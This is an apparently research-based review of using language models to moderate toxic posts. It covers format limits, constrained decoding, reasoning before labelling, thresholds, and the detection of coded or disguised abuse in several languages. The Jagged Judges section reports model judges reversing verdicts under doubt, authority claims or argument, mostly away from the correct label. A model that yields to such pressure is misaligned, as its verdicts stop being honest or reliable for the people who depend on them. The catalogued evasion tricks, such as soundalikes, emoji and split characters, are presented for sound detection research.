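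Asking a model to explain its label doesn't improve the label if the explanation comes second. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) has a hate speech prompt that allows a one-word answer, "true" or "false". A second version, labelled "chain of thought" (the usual name for having a model write out its reasoning), asks for a short explanation after the answer. The model has already given its label by then, so the explanation can justify the label but can't change it. The paper's debate prompt, by contrast, shows the model its own explanation and another model's before asking for an updated answer, so the explanations can affect the new label.

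### Do format limits reduce accuracy?

The dispute largely goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam, Wu and colleagues tested five models of the time on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The models answered in ordinary language, in a data format that the prompt asked for, or in JSON mode, where the provider enforces JSON, a common data format.

Format limits hurt reasoning. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 got 76% right in plain text and 49% when the prompt gave it a JSON template to fill in. Only about 0.1% of its JSON output was unreadable, so unreadable answers can't explain the drop. On another task, joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't inform the answer.

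On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode often did about as well as the other methods and sometimes better, most clearly when Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose among 49 possible diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that a short list of permitted answers keeps a model from giving answers outside it. One of their four classification tasks, labelling stereotypes, is the closest this material comes to moderation.

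Judging toxicity can resemble either kind of task. Matching a plain insult to a written policy is ordinary classification, but working out that a chili pepper stands for a grammatical particle, and then that the speaker is teasing, takes several steps. If the 2024 pattern carries over, requiring a one-digit answer should do little harm on plain insults and more on posts that take several steps to interpret.

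### The prompt or the mask

The 2024 experiments did not establish whether asking for a format or enforcing it caused the damage. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two by running the same prompt with and without enforcement. It tested six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and four available only through their makers' services, on maths, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

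Most of the accuracy loss came from asking for a format rather than enforcing it. Lee and colleagues compared 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format. Of the 39 with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it when the prompt asked for the format. Asking lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%, but raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%. Free-form answers were 61.5% accurate.

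Recent closed models mostly did not show this loss. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored one to three points higher on average when the prompt asked for a format, while the older GPT-5 nano scored five points lower. But when the software forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its maths score dropped by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues think its training had prepared it only for enforced JSON.

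The required formats had a field for reasoning, so these figures don't measure the effect of allowing only a digit. Removing the reasoning altogether might do more harm, since correct answers turned into wrong ones most often when the format made them much shorter or much longer than usual. At those extremes, the rate passed 40%. The effect may be smaller for moderation, because a maths problem can take hundreds of tokens to solve, while two sentences may be enough to analyse a comment.

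Lee and colleagues also cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues (2025) that a model with a finite set of outputs and no room to reason can solve only the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. This formalizes the point that a one-digit answer must come from a single pass through the model's layers. The proof doesn't establish how many posts need more than one pass.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend enforcement more strongly. They agree that the prompt causes the loss, and argue that earlier comparisons made enforcement look harmful because the enforced and free answers came from different prompts or had to take different forms. Their main argument is a short proof. Let Z be the total probability of the permitted tokens. Blocking the rest divides the probability of each permitted token by Z:

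p(correct, with the mask) = p(correct, without it) / Z

Z can't be more than 1, so a mask that permits the correct answer never makes that answer less probable. In the soup example Z is 0.47, so if the comment is toxic, the mask raises the chance of sampling the right digit from 0.27 to 0.574. For a label of several tokens, Z is the product of the totals at each step.

The proof assumes that the prompt and any earlier reasoning are fixed, and that an answer software can't extract counts as wrong. Those assumptions are reasonable when the model has finished reasoning and only needs to report its answer. They fit a label-only prompt less well, because the mask blocks "This", which might have been the first word of a good analysis that ended in the right digit.

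Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with and without the mask, keeping the prompt and the expected format the same. The models had between 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the tests were mainly maths and letter puzzles. The models did as well or better with the mask. The steadiest gains, of up to 17.4%, came from blocking answers that couldn't be right. For instance, if a puzzle asks for the last letters of four names, the software can block any answer that isn't four letters long.

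The mask helps much less with toxicity labels. Both digits are valid answers for every post, so it can prevent unusable replies but can't rule out the wrong digit.

The two studies still differ on whether enforcing the format slightly hurts or slightly helps, and scoring may explain part of the difference. When Lee and colleagues couldn't read a reply in the required format, they searched it for the answer before marking it wrong, so fewer replies were marked wrong for formatting errors that enforcement would have prevented.

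### What happens when the task is classification

The setup in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) is closer to a moderation prompt, with models sorting texts into categories without writing any reasoning first. The paper tested eleven open models, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, on five datasets with between 3 and 151 possible labels. The tasks included classifying customers' requests to a bank, newsgroup topics and the sentiment of reviews.

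Enforcing the labels with a mask lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, from 24.5% to 22.0%. Gemma 4 31B, one of the largest, scored 80.1% with or without the mask. Most of the small model's loss came from the banking dataset, which has 77 labels, many of them several tokens long. The mask corrected 1.7% of its answers there but made 11.6% wrong. A likely reason is that a mask works one token at a time, so it can lead the model to start a label it would not have chosen as a whole.

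That can't happen with a single digit. The most similar case is a fact-checking dataset whose three labels each start with a different token. On that dataset, the mask fixed 1.1% of the small model's answers and broke 0.2%. So forcing the answer to be 0 or 1 is probably safe even for a small model. It is barely necessary for a large one, since Gemma 4 31B gave an unusable answer about once in 10,000 times.

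The choice of label mattered more than the mask. When Cook and Song replaced meaningful labels with single-token codes such as A, B and C, average accuracy under enforcement, excluding the two small Llama models, fell from 72.3% to 66.7%. Gemma 4 31B lost less than one point. A prompt that uses 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic also replaces words with codes, though two codes are far easier to track than 77. An operator could test in an afternoon whether the digits reduce accuracy by asking for "toxic" or "safe" instead.

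Changing a single sentence in the prompt can also change accuracy a great deal. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, asked MedGemma, a medical model that reads images, to sort pictures of bowel tissue into nine types. Two prompts asked for a probability for each type. One ended by forbidding commentary, reasoning, a chosen answer or any other text, and the other ended by telling the model to respond in exactly this format and nothing else. Accuracy was 18.8 points higher with the second ending on images from one set of clinics and 19.1 points higher on images from another.

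The second ending sounds almost as strict, but with it MedGemma discussed each tissue type in prose before giving any numbers. In a pilot, 92 of 100 replies hit the 256-token limit before finishing, so Sinhal and colleagues raised the limit to 1,024 for the main comparison. Much of the gain may therefore come from reasoning that the stricter ending had suppressed. But the stricter ending also forbade the model from choosing an answer, whereas a one-digit prompt requires it to choose, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two prohibitions.

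MedGemma was also unusually sensitive to the strict prompt. Sinhal and colleagues tested it and three other models with that prompt and with one that asked for the three likeliest types. MedGemma scored more than 20 points lower with the strict prompt, while the others scored only 2 to 5 points lower. The others included Gemma 3 27B, the general-purpose model from the same family, so an operator can't assume that a prompt that barely affects one model will barely affect a closely related one.

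None of these five studies measured toxicity labels. Their results suggest that enforcing a one-digit format is unlikely to reduce accuracy much, but they give good reason to worry about forbidding a model to reason. Measuring how much that reduces accuracy on real comments requires tests on both toxic and harmless text.

### How stable is a yes-or-no verdict?

In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta had nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge 100 deliberately borderline items from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and benign statements about demographic groups. Each model judged the items once as toxic or benign and once on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then repeated the question, made changes to the prompt that should not matter, or argued with the verdict for up to ten rounds.

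| What the researchers did | Yes-or-no verdicts that changed | Five-point verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the same question at temperature 0 | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Added a random string and told the model to ignore it | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Swapped the order of two opposing arguments | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Expressed mild doubt | 18.8% | 10.2% |
| Gave a counterargument | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Claimed expert authority | 16.7% | 10.0% |
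| Claimed that three reviewers disagreed | 25.1% | 19.3% |
| Had another language model argue the opposite | 68.6% | 62.4% |

The last row counts a verdict as changed if at least one of three persuading models succeeded.

The yes-or-no verdicts changed more often in every test, and the label probabilities suggest this is because a small shift in the scores can reverse a verdict. If a post has a p(1) of 0.574, a shift of just over 0.3 in the gap between the scores for `1` and `0` turns the `1` into a `0`. On a five-point scale, the same shift might only move the verdict from 4 to 3.

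But the comparison favours the five-point scale, because the two columns count changes differently. Any switch counts on the yes-or-no scale, while a verdict on the five-point scale has to move by at least two points. If a platform removes everything rated 4 or higher, a post that moves from 3 to 4 would be removed, yet the study would count its verdict as unchanged. A fairer test would convert each rating into "remove" or "keep" and count how often that decision changed. The gap under repetition, 5.1% against 1.1%, could then shrink a lot.

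The experiment also doesn't compare bare labels with explained ones. The models could reply in free text, and GPT-5 extracted the verdict after each challenge. Since all the items were borderline, the models would probably change their verdicts less often on ordinary comments. When the researchers also tested a random sample from a safety dataset, most kinds of pressure changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often than on the dataset's borderline items.

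For a system that labels each post once, only the first three rows of the table matter much. The others would matter if a platform let a language model handle appeals, an example the paper gives. Persistent argument mostly made the verdicts worse. Across the five datasets with gold labels, 56–63% of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from the gold label, as did 70% when another model was arguing. The five-point toxicity ratings were one of three statistically significant exceptions. When the researchers claimed that three reviewers disagreed, 58% of the changes to those ratings were corrections.

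The study also tested two versions of Grok 4.1, one with a reasoning phase and one without. On the yes-or-no toxicity items, the reasoning version kept 92% of its verdicts under pressure, averaged over the six kinds of pressure, and the other version kept 57%. But when the same question was repeated without any challenge, the reasoning version changed 11.7% of its verdicts across all six datasets, against 3.1% for the other version. This is likely because it writes somewhat different reasoning notes each time, which can lead to a different label. Reasoning seems to have made this model's verdicts more resistant to pressure, but these figures don't show whether it made them more accurate.

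### Reasoning first on hate speech

The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) gives a more favorable account of reasoning. It reports that models do significantly better on nuanced hate speech when they write out their reasoning before the label than when they answer directly. In its example, a model that answers directly may find nothing wrong with the sentence "He's one of those people", while a model that reasons first can write that "those people" refers to a minority and implies that they are undesirable, and then label the sentence as hate speech.

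Written reasoning can also lead the model to flag a harmless remark. In the example, the reasoning supplies a target that the sentence doesn't name, but without context, "those people" could just as well be people who talk in cinemas. Better results on a collection of veiled hate speech don't show how often this mistake happens on an ordinary forum, where most comments are harmless. Suppose that on the invented forum from earlier, with 80 toxic posts and 920 harmless ones, reasoning caught 8 more toxic posts but raised the false positive rate by two percentage points. The forum would then wrongly flag about 18 more harmless posts.

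The survey also describes HateCOT, a collection of more than 52,000 examples of abuse with written explanations. Training on it helped models handle kinds of abuse they had not seen before. This suggests that explanations are useful in training, but it doesn't show whether asking for one in a zero-shot prompt helps.

*Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) ran the kind of controlled comparison that would settle this question for toxicity, but on how difficult texts are to read. People judge both readability and toxicity against a written scale. Five open models gave either an enforced label straight away or a label after reasoning, and reasoning first gave considerably better results.

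They also found that direct answers improve when the prompt defines the reading levels. Removing those definitions cut the rank correlation between Qwen3.5-9B's labels and the human ones from 0.598 to 0.465. A moderator who can't use reasoning can at least keep the definitions in the policy.

### What the remedies cost

An operator can relax a label-only rule in three main ways. The model can reason before giving the label, the operator can split the work between two calls, or the model can answer directly while the operator tunes a threshold on the label's probability. The table compares their costs for one post, assuming 400 tokens for the policy and post together and 150 for an analysis.

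| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 400 | 1 |
| Reason first, then label | 1 | 400 | 151 |
| Two passes | 2 | 950 | 151 |
| Label probability with a threshold | 1 | 400 | 1 |

Most of the delay comes from writing tokens, because a model writes them one at a time but can process its input in parallel. A label that would be almost instant therefore takes perhaps a few seconds if the model reasons first. At one million posts a day, the model would write 151 million tokens instead of one million.

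A model could reason first and still end its reply with a machine-readable 0 or 1. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method in which the model writes freely and the software constrains its output only when it is ready to answer. In their tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens to the free-form reply.

In the two-pass version, the first call analyses the post and the second uses that analysis to return only a label. Lee and colleagues found this approach safer on their reasoning tasks than switching on the model's own reasoning phase. Answering freely and then reformatting significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. The reasoning phase improved results in 43, by more on average, but worsened them in 11. In moderation, the second call can repeat a mistake from the first. If the analysis treats a joke as a threat, the second call, which only has to supply a digit,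 will probably label it as one.

Reading the probability takes almost no extra computation per post, but the operator needs access to the model's scores. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them. According to *Jagged Judges*, many services that sell access to leading models no longer reveal the scores, partly because competitors could use them to copy the models.

If the probabilities could be taken at face value, the threshold would follow from how bad each mistake is. Flagging a post with probability p of being toxic risks a false positive with probability 1 − p, and leaving it up risks a false negative with probability p. Flagging does less expected harm when

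p > harm of a false positive / (harm of a false positive + harm of a false negative)

An operator who considers a missed abusive post 1.5 times as bad as a wrongly removed one should use a threshold of 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 0.4. A threshold of 0.7 makes sense only if a wrongful removal is about 2.3 times as bad as a miss.

The probabilities can be badly calibrated, though. When Gemma 4 31B answered Cook and Song's questions with single-letter codes, its probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 points on average. It was right 80% of the time, so assigning 100% to every answer would have produced about the same error. If a toxicity model behaves the same way, nearly all its probabilities will be close to 0 or 1. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 will then change few labels, and the useful threshold might be as high as 0.99.

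The order of the probabilities is more informative than their size. Cook and Song measured how often a correct answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. Methods based on label probabilities reached 74–77% on average, compared with 57–66% for asking the model how confident it was or asking the same question ten times and counting the answers. Similarly, in Sinhal and colleagues' tissue images, the model's scores for its first answer token separated right from wrong answers better than the probabilities it wrote down, by a wide margin at one centre and a narrow one at the other.

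An operator therefore has to tune the threshold on posts that people have labelled, for example by choosing the point at which the model flags as many posts as human raters do. The main drawback is the labelling effort. A sample of 1,000 posts from the invented forum contains only 80 toxic ones, so if the model catches 60% of them, that figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. With three raters per post, even this rough estimate takes 3,000 human judgements, and the operator should check it again whenever the model, the policy or the mix of posts changes.

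Letting a model reason before it labels a post gives the operator a better-considered verdict but takes away the means of adjusting it with a threshold. Thieffry and Martinc point out that once a model has written "this is a threat", the label is already settled, so the probability of the next digit is practically 0 or 1. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 after the reasoning would restore some control, because the operator could choose the rating at which to start removing posts.

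Using the two remedies on different posts may be more practical. A platform could get a quick label for every post, check its probability, and request a reasoned answer only when the probability falls in an uncertain band. If that band held 100 of the forum's 1,000 posts, the model would generate about 16,000 tokens instead of 151,000. This approach can miss posts that the model mislabels with high confidence. If the model processes "grass mud horse" as a remark about an animal, the probability of a `1` may be close to zero, and the post will never get a reasoned answer.

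## Helping models recover the meaning of coded language

A model that interprets "grass mud horse" as an animal may only need a hint that the words sound like something else. In *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, Fillies and Paschke (2024) gave GPT-4 hints of this kind for algospeak, wording that people adopt to get past moderation software, such as "leg booty" for "LGBT". They sorted 69 terms into seven types and, in each prompt, told GPT-4 what kind of change to expect before asking what the term meant. For "leg booty", they told it to consider what the words sound like. GPT-4 gave the right meaning for 54 of the 68 terms it answered, or 79.4%.

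A moderator can give that hint for a new post only if they already know which trick its author used. A general prompt has to describe all the likely tricks and have the model identify which one applies, if any.

### Eleven ways to hide a word

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) presents such a prompt. It contains a taxonomy of coded language with 11 mechanisms, divided into 33 finer types. The taxonomy sorts expressions only by how the writer hides the meaning and how the reader recovers it, ignoring the topic and the writer's motive. "Passed away" is a euphemism, "covidiot" blends two words, and Pig Latin follows a rule that the reader can reverse. To understand "The Rock" as Dwayne Johnson, the reader has to know the nickname. About 15% of the expressions in the paper's data combined several mechanisms.

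The test set has 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, all in English and from October 2025 or later. Two annotators marked the coded words before naming the mechanism, so a post didn't have to fit the taxonomy to count as coded. They agreed well on which posts were coded (a kappa of 0.85). Firoozfar and colleagues oversampled posts with likely code words, and 44.8% of the final set is coded.

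They compared six versions of the prompt: one without a taxonomy, four with taxonomies from earlier research (including Fillies and Paschke's seven types), and one with their own. All six include the same four worked examples, so none is zero-shot. The table compares the version without a taxonomy to the one with all 11 mechanisms.

| Model | Accuracy | Coded posts found | Uncoded posts flagged |
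|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.785 → 0.843 | 60% → 77% | 7% → 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.822 → 0.832 | 72% → 80% | 9% → 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.798 → 0.828 | 67% → 73% | 10% → 10% |

With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 found about 150 more coded posts and wrongly flagged about 36 more uncoded ones. Sonnet 4.6 found about 74 more and wrongly flagged about 55 more, so its accuracy barely rose. DeepSeek V4 found about 58 more without extra false positives.

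The models also had to copy out the exact coded words, which researchers call spans. GPT-5.4's recall on spans rose from 0.483 to 0.623, while its precision fell from 0.791 to 0.707. Sonnet 4.6's recall also rose and its precision fell, but by smaller amounts. DeepSeek V4 improved on both.

GPT-5.4 found more posts of every kind when it had the taxonomy:

| Mechanism | How the writer hides the meaning | Coded posts | Found without taxonomy | Found with taxonomy |
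|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Alters or masks characters | 151 | 79% | 94% |
| Sound | Uses something that sounds similar | 331 | 65% | 76% |
| Shortening | Uses initials or clips a word | 240 | 59% | 72% |
| Formal code | Applies a rule that can be reversed | 63 | 59% | 95% |
| Reassigned sign | Gives an ordinary word or number a second meaning | 128 | 56% | 71% |
| Word formation | Blends words or adds endings | 56 | 52% | 82% |
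| Nickname | Renames a known person or company | 29 | 62% | 100% |
| Indirect phrasing | Uses a euphemism or a vague description | 135 | 65% | 76% |
| Metaphor | Names something similar or associated | 45 | 73% | 93% |
| Picture | Uses emoji or symbols | 72 | 83% | 93% |
| Other language | Translates the word or changes the script | 10 | 40% | 80% |

Among the mechanisms with at least 30 posts, the biggest gain was for formal codes, where the model has probably learned the rule already and only needs a prompt to try it. The categories are the paper's own, as the paper notes, so breaking down the results this way favors its taxonomy over older ones.

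### When an incomplete list does harm

Adding an older taxonomy to the prompt lowered accuracy in 7 of 12 combinations of model and taxonomy. For instance, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 0.785 to 0.766 with a 2014 list of ways to disguise people's names in Chinese. Firoozfar and colleagues conclude that a taxonomy helps only if it covers enough of the mechanisms people use.

A simpler explanation is the wording of the prompt. Every version with a taxonomy tells the model to consider only disguises that fit the listed categories, while the version without one has no such limit. If the list is short, a model that follows this instruction has to ignore any disguise outside it. Adding a final category for "any other disguise" would show whether an incomplete list is harmful in itself.

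The same instruction complicates another test, in which Firoozfar and colleagues removed one mechanism at a time. Each removal lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points, which they take as evidence that every category is useful. But removing the "other language" category cost 2.4 points, or about 48 posts, although only ten posts use that mechanism. Most of that loss must have another cause. Perhaps GPT-5.4 applies the remaining categories differently when one is missing, or its accuracy shifts by a point or two whenever the prompt changes. The second explanation would also make Sonnet 4.6's one-point gain hard to trust.

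The prompt also requires the model to give its verdict first and the meaning of the coded words last. Unless the model has a separate reasoning phase, it writes the meaning too late to improve the verdict, though the taxonomy can still help.

### Coded does not mean toxic

All of these figures measure whether a model notices that a post is coded, not whether the post is toxic. One of the paper's examples is "DV" for domestic violence. Flagging a survivor who writes "DV" so that software won't bury her post counts as a correct detection, just as flagging someone who hides a slur does. Firoozfar and colleagues warn against using the taxonomy for automatic enforcement, partly because vulnerable people also use coded language to protect themselves. They suggest using it as an early screen, followed by a separate judgement of intent, target and harm.

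Even as a screen, GPT-5.4 could produce mostly false positives on a site where coded language is rare. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, found coded language in only 19 of 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of American restaurants. If GPT-5.4 had the same error rates on similar reviews as it had on the English posts, about 97% of its flags would be wrong, with or without the taxonomy.

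Wan and colleagues studied how Chinese-speaking customers hide the meaning of bad reviews from restaurant owners and translation software. Their paper's title refers to one such code, *bào chī* ("newspaper eat"), which sounds like *bù hǎo chī* ("not tasty") said quickly. They built a set of 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded, by searching a much larger collection for known codes.

Firoozfar and colleagues used 800 of these reviews to test whether their taxonomy works in another language. Of these, 392 were coded, so always answering "not coded" would be 51% accurate. The taxonomy raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 58.3% to 70.0%, Sonnet 4.6's from 71.9% to 80.7% and DeepSeek V4's from 54.9% to 62.9%. This time, all four older taxonomies also beat the prompt with no taxonomy for every model. An incomplete taxonomy seems to help when a model would otherwise miss most of the codes.

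The models still missed many coded reviews. With the full taxonomy, DeepSeek V4 found only 26% of them, whereas the older DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79% in Wan and colleagues' own test. The definitions in the prompts probably explain much of this gap, and for DeepSeek they may have mattered more than the taxonomy. Firoozfar and colleagues tell the model to mark an expression only if its hidden meaning is sensitive or likely to attract moderation. A hidden complaint about the food might narrowly qualify, because their rule mentions harm to reputation. But the most common code in the reviews is a cute spelling of the particle *de*, roughly "of", and another replaces "super" with "fried chicken". Wan and colleagues' annotators counted both as coded, but a model that followed the prompt would not mark them.

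### Disguised abuse in Chinese

In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how disguised wording affects toxicity labels. They took 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive, and replaced about 30% of the characters with soundalikes or emoji, then asked for a label of 0 or 1. With a Chinese prompt, GPT-4o's macro F1 fell from 0.796 on the original sentences to 0.727 with soundalikes and 0.754 with emoji.

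Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, built a larger benchmark, CNTP, with eight kinds of disguise:

- visually similar characters
- characters split into their parts
- traditional instead of simplified characters
- the initials of a word's pinyin (its spelling in Latin letters)
- the full pinyin
- soundalikes
- characters in a different order
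- emoji

The researchers applied each method to the insulting words in 2,533 toxic sentences and discarded the few results that native speakers found unreadable. Nine models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, then gave each remaining sentence a toxicity label of 0 or 1 and quoted any toxic part they found.

With a Chinese prompt, the nine models caught between 72% and 92% of the plain toxic sentences, and between 60% and 86% of the disguised ones on average. Soundalikes were the hardest to catch, with detection rates from 39% to 68%. GPT-4o caught 73% of the disguised sentences with the Chinese prompt, but 44% with an English translation of it. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

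One disguise, writing the insults in traditional characters, made abuse easier for GPT-4o to catch. It flagged 81% of the toxic sentences in their plain form and 94% in the disguised form. The meaning was the same, so GPT-4o must have been reacting partly to the script. A stray traditional word in a simplified sentence may usefully draw attention to the insult. But if traditional characters alone make the model more likely to flag a sentence, it could wrongly flag ordinary writers from Taiwan or Hong Kong.

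CNTP can't rule out that a model is flagging disguise rather than toxicity, because Yang and colleagues disguised only toxic sentences. A model that flagged every disguise it detected would get an excellent detection rate, and its false-positive rate would hardly reveal the problem, because that rate is measured on harmless comments with no disguise.

### Do examples make models flag normal text?

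Yang and colleagues tried three ways to help GPT-4o-mini understand text disguised with split characters, pinyin initials and emoji. They added ten examples of each kind of disguise to the prompt, each with a label and a short analysis. They also fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on as few as ten examples. Finally, they wrote a prompt that had the model look for signs of abuse and write out the restored text before giving a 0 or a 1.

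| Method | Split characters caught | Pinyin initials caught | Emoji caught | Normal comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| Disguised examples in the prompt | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| Written decoding step | 97.3% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 3.2% |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |

On the invented forum from earlier, with 920 harmless posts, these rates would produce about 25 wrongful flags with the original prompt, 37 with examples, 29 with the decoding step and 281 after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues say in their abstract that both examples and fine-tuning may make models "overcorrect", but their figures clearly support this only for fine-tuning. With examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3 flagged 2.5% of the normal comments instead of 2.2%, while its detection of pinyin initials rose from 42% to 86%.

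The kind of example also seems to matter. A longer version of the original prompt included eight examples of toxic and harmless sentences, none of them disguised. With that version, GPT-4o-mini caught only 25% of the insults written as pinyin initials, half as many as before. These examples may have taught it to look for open abuse.

GPT-4o-mini often reached the correct verdict while misreading the disguised words. Native speakers who checked its interpretations found that, with examples in the prompt, it misread 73% of the split characters, 60% of the pinyin initials and 30% of the emoji. The decoding step reduced all three rates, to 48%, 39% and 13%. These percentages are rough because they appear to be based on only 20 to 30 texts.

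Misreading a disguised text matters less when every such text is toxic, as in CNTP, because a wrong guess about its meaning still leads to the right label. On a forum where people also disguise jokes, it could easily lead to a false positive. Yang and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that flagged a comment in which the writer used emoji to praise someone for running five kilometres a day and joked that their own legs would break.

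### Korean sentences with harmless twins

The Korean benchmark KOTOX avoids this weakness. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built it from 2,294 pairs of sentences, one toxic and one neutral, with roughly the same content. They made three disguised versions of each pair and applied the same kinds of disguise to both sentences, so a model can't score well by flagging whatever looks odd.

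KOTOX tests classification and restoration separately. For classification, Lee, Kim and colleagues mostly used small dedicated classifiers. A multilingual classifier trained on plain sentences had an F1 of 95.1 out of 100 on plain text and 53.7 on disguised text. When trained on disguised sentences instead, it scored 89.6 on disguised text and 96.3 on plain text. Training on disguised sentences did no harm here, unlike the fine-tuning on CNTP. But Lee, Kim and colleagues used 5,505 training items, including disguised neutral sentences, while Yang and colleagues used at most 40, so it is hard to say whether the amount or the balance of the data made the difference.

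In the restoration task, the models had to turn disguised neutral sentences back into plain Korean. The table gives chrF scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely the characters in the models' output matched those in the original sentences.

| Who restored the text | No examples | Five examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smaller open models | 8–15 | 14–21 | 34–40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 53 | not tested |
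| Native speakers | 82 | – | – |

The three native speakers worked on a sample of 500 test sentences and were scored with chrF, the same strict measure of wording used for the models. Their score shows that the disguised sentences were still readable, so the models' low scores reflect a real difficulty with Korean wordplay.

A third KOTOX task shows that restoring a sentence and judging it are different skills. Lee, Kim and colleagues asked models to rewrite disguised abuse as a plain, neutral sentence. Giving the models five examples brought their rewrites closer to the reference sentences, but the rewrites also scored slightly higher for toxicity on Perspective, often because the models had restored the insult without removing it.

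Lee, Kim and colleagues didn't give the restored text to a classifier, so KOTOX shows how well models restore and classify text as separate tasks, but not whether better restoration leads to more accurate classification.

### Hiding from software without losing readers

Someone who disguises a message for a wide audience needs most readers to see through the disguise. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe this as a trade-off. If U is the share of readers who understand a message and D is the chance that software detects it, the writer wants to maximize

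U × (1 − D)

Heavier disguise lowers both the share of readers who understand a message and the chance that software catches it. Suppose that 90% of readers understand a lightly disguised message and that software catches it 80% of the time. Multiplying the share who understand it by the chance that it evades detection gives 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. If a heavier disguise cuts detection to 10% but only 15% of readers understand it, the result falls to 0.15 × 0.9, or 0.135. Moderation can therefore limit a message's audience even when the software misses it, by pushing the writer towards codes that few people know.

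Fillies and colleagues tested both sides of the trade-off, using false claims about COVID-19 rather than toxic posts. They disguised 20 claims in seven ways at five strengths, producing 700 items, and asked seven models to detect the misinformation and, separately, to restore the altered words. Both abilities generally declined as the disguise got heavier, but the type of disguise mattered more than the choice of model. Simple respellings had little effect on the models. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the claims at the heaviest level of one common kind of respelling. Code words were much harder to restore. GPT-4o-mini recovered the original word only 40% of the time when a claim contained a single code word.

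It still flagged most of those claims because the rest of the sentence contained enough clues. Similarly, DeepSeek often judged the toxicity of Chouxiang language correctly without a full translation. Some disguised posts therefore do not need a decoding step. Decoding should help most when the abuse is in the hidden word and the rest of the sentence could be innocent.

The study had no human readers, so its figures for understanding measure only how well models restore words. Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with people are still needed. In KOTOX, native speakers restored Korean sentences far better than GPT-4.1 did, which suggests that the difference between people and models is large. A disguised word that a model can't restore may be obvious to its intended readers, especially if they share a community's slang. Fillies and colleagues also counted a restored word as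 correct only if it was at least 95% similar to the original, so some reasonable synonyms may have counted as failures.

### When a decoding step helps

The evidence suggests that a decoding step is likely to help when the prompt explains how the language is coded, the model sees enough context to choose between possible meanings, and the model writes out the restored text before giving its verdict.

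Firoozfar and colleagues tested the first of these most directly, but only for detecting coded language. Yang and colleagues tested a decoding prompt for toxicity, but the prompt describes the same three kinds of disguise used in their test. They didn't try it on kinds it doesn't mention, such as soundalikes, which were the hardest for most models. New disguises appear all the time, so an operator would want to know how well the prompt works on unlisted kinds before relying on it.

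The main evidence on whether context helps comes from Fillies and Paschke, who gave GPT-4 an example sentence for each of the 14 terms it had got wrong. It then deciphered 13 of them, raising its total to 67 of 68 (98.5%). This method slightly overstates the benefit of context, because they retried only the failures, so a misleading sentence could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. They also asked only what the terms meant. None of the toxicity tests showed the model the conversation around a disguised post, although readers often learn from that conversation whether two people are friends.

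Toxicity tests give some support for having models write down the restored text. Xiao and colleagues tried a hint without this step, adding the pinyin of each sentence to the prompt. A soundalike has the same or nearly the same pinyin as the word it replaces, so the hint contained most of what a model needed to undo the disguise. But the model still had to work out the hidden word without writing it down, and answer 0 or 1. With Chinese instructions, the hint lowered macro F1 on soundalikes by two or three points for the three open models. It raised GPT-4o's slightly, from 0.727 to 0.741, although the paper's text states that all the models got worse. Yang and colleagues' written step produced much larger gains, but on other disguises and with another model.

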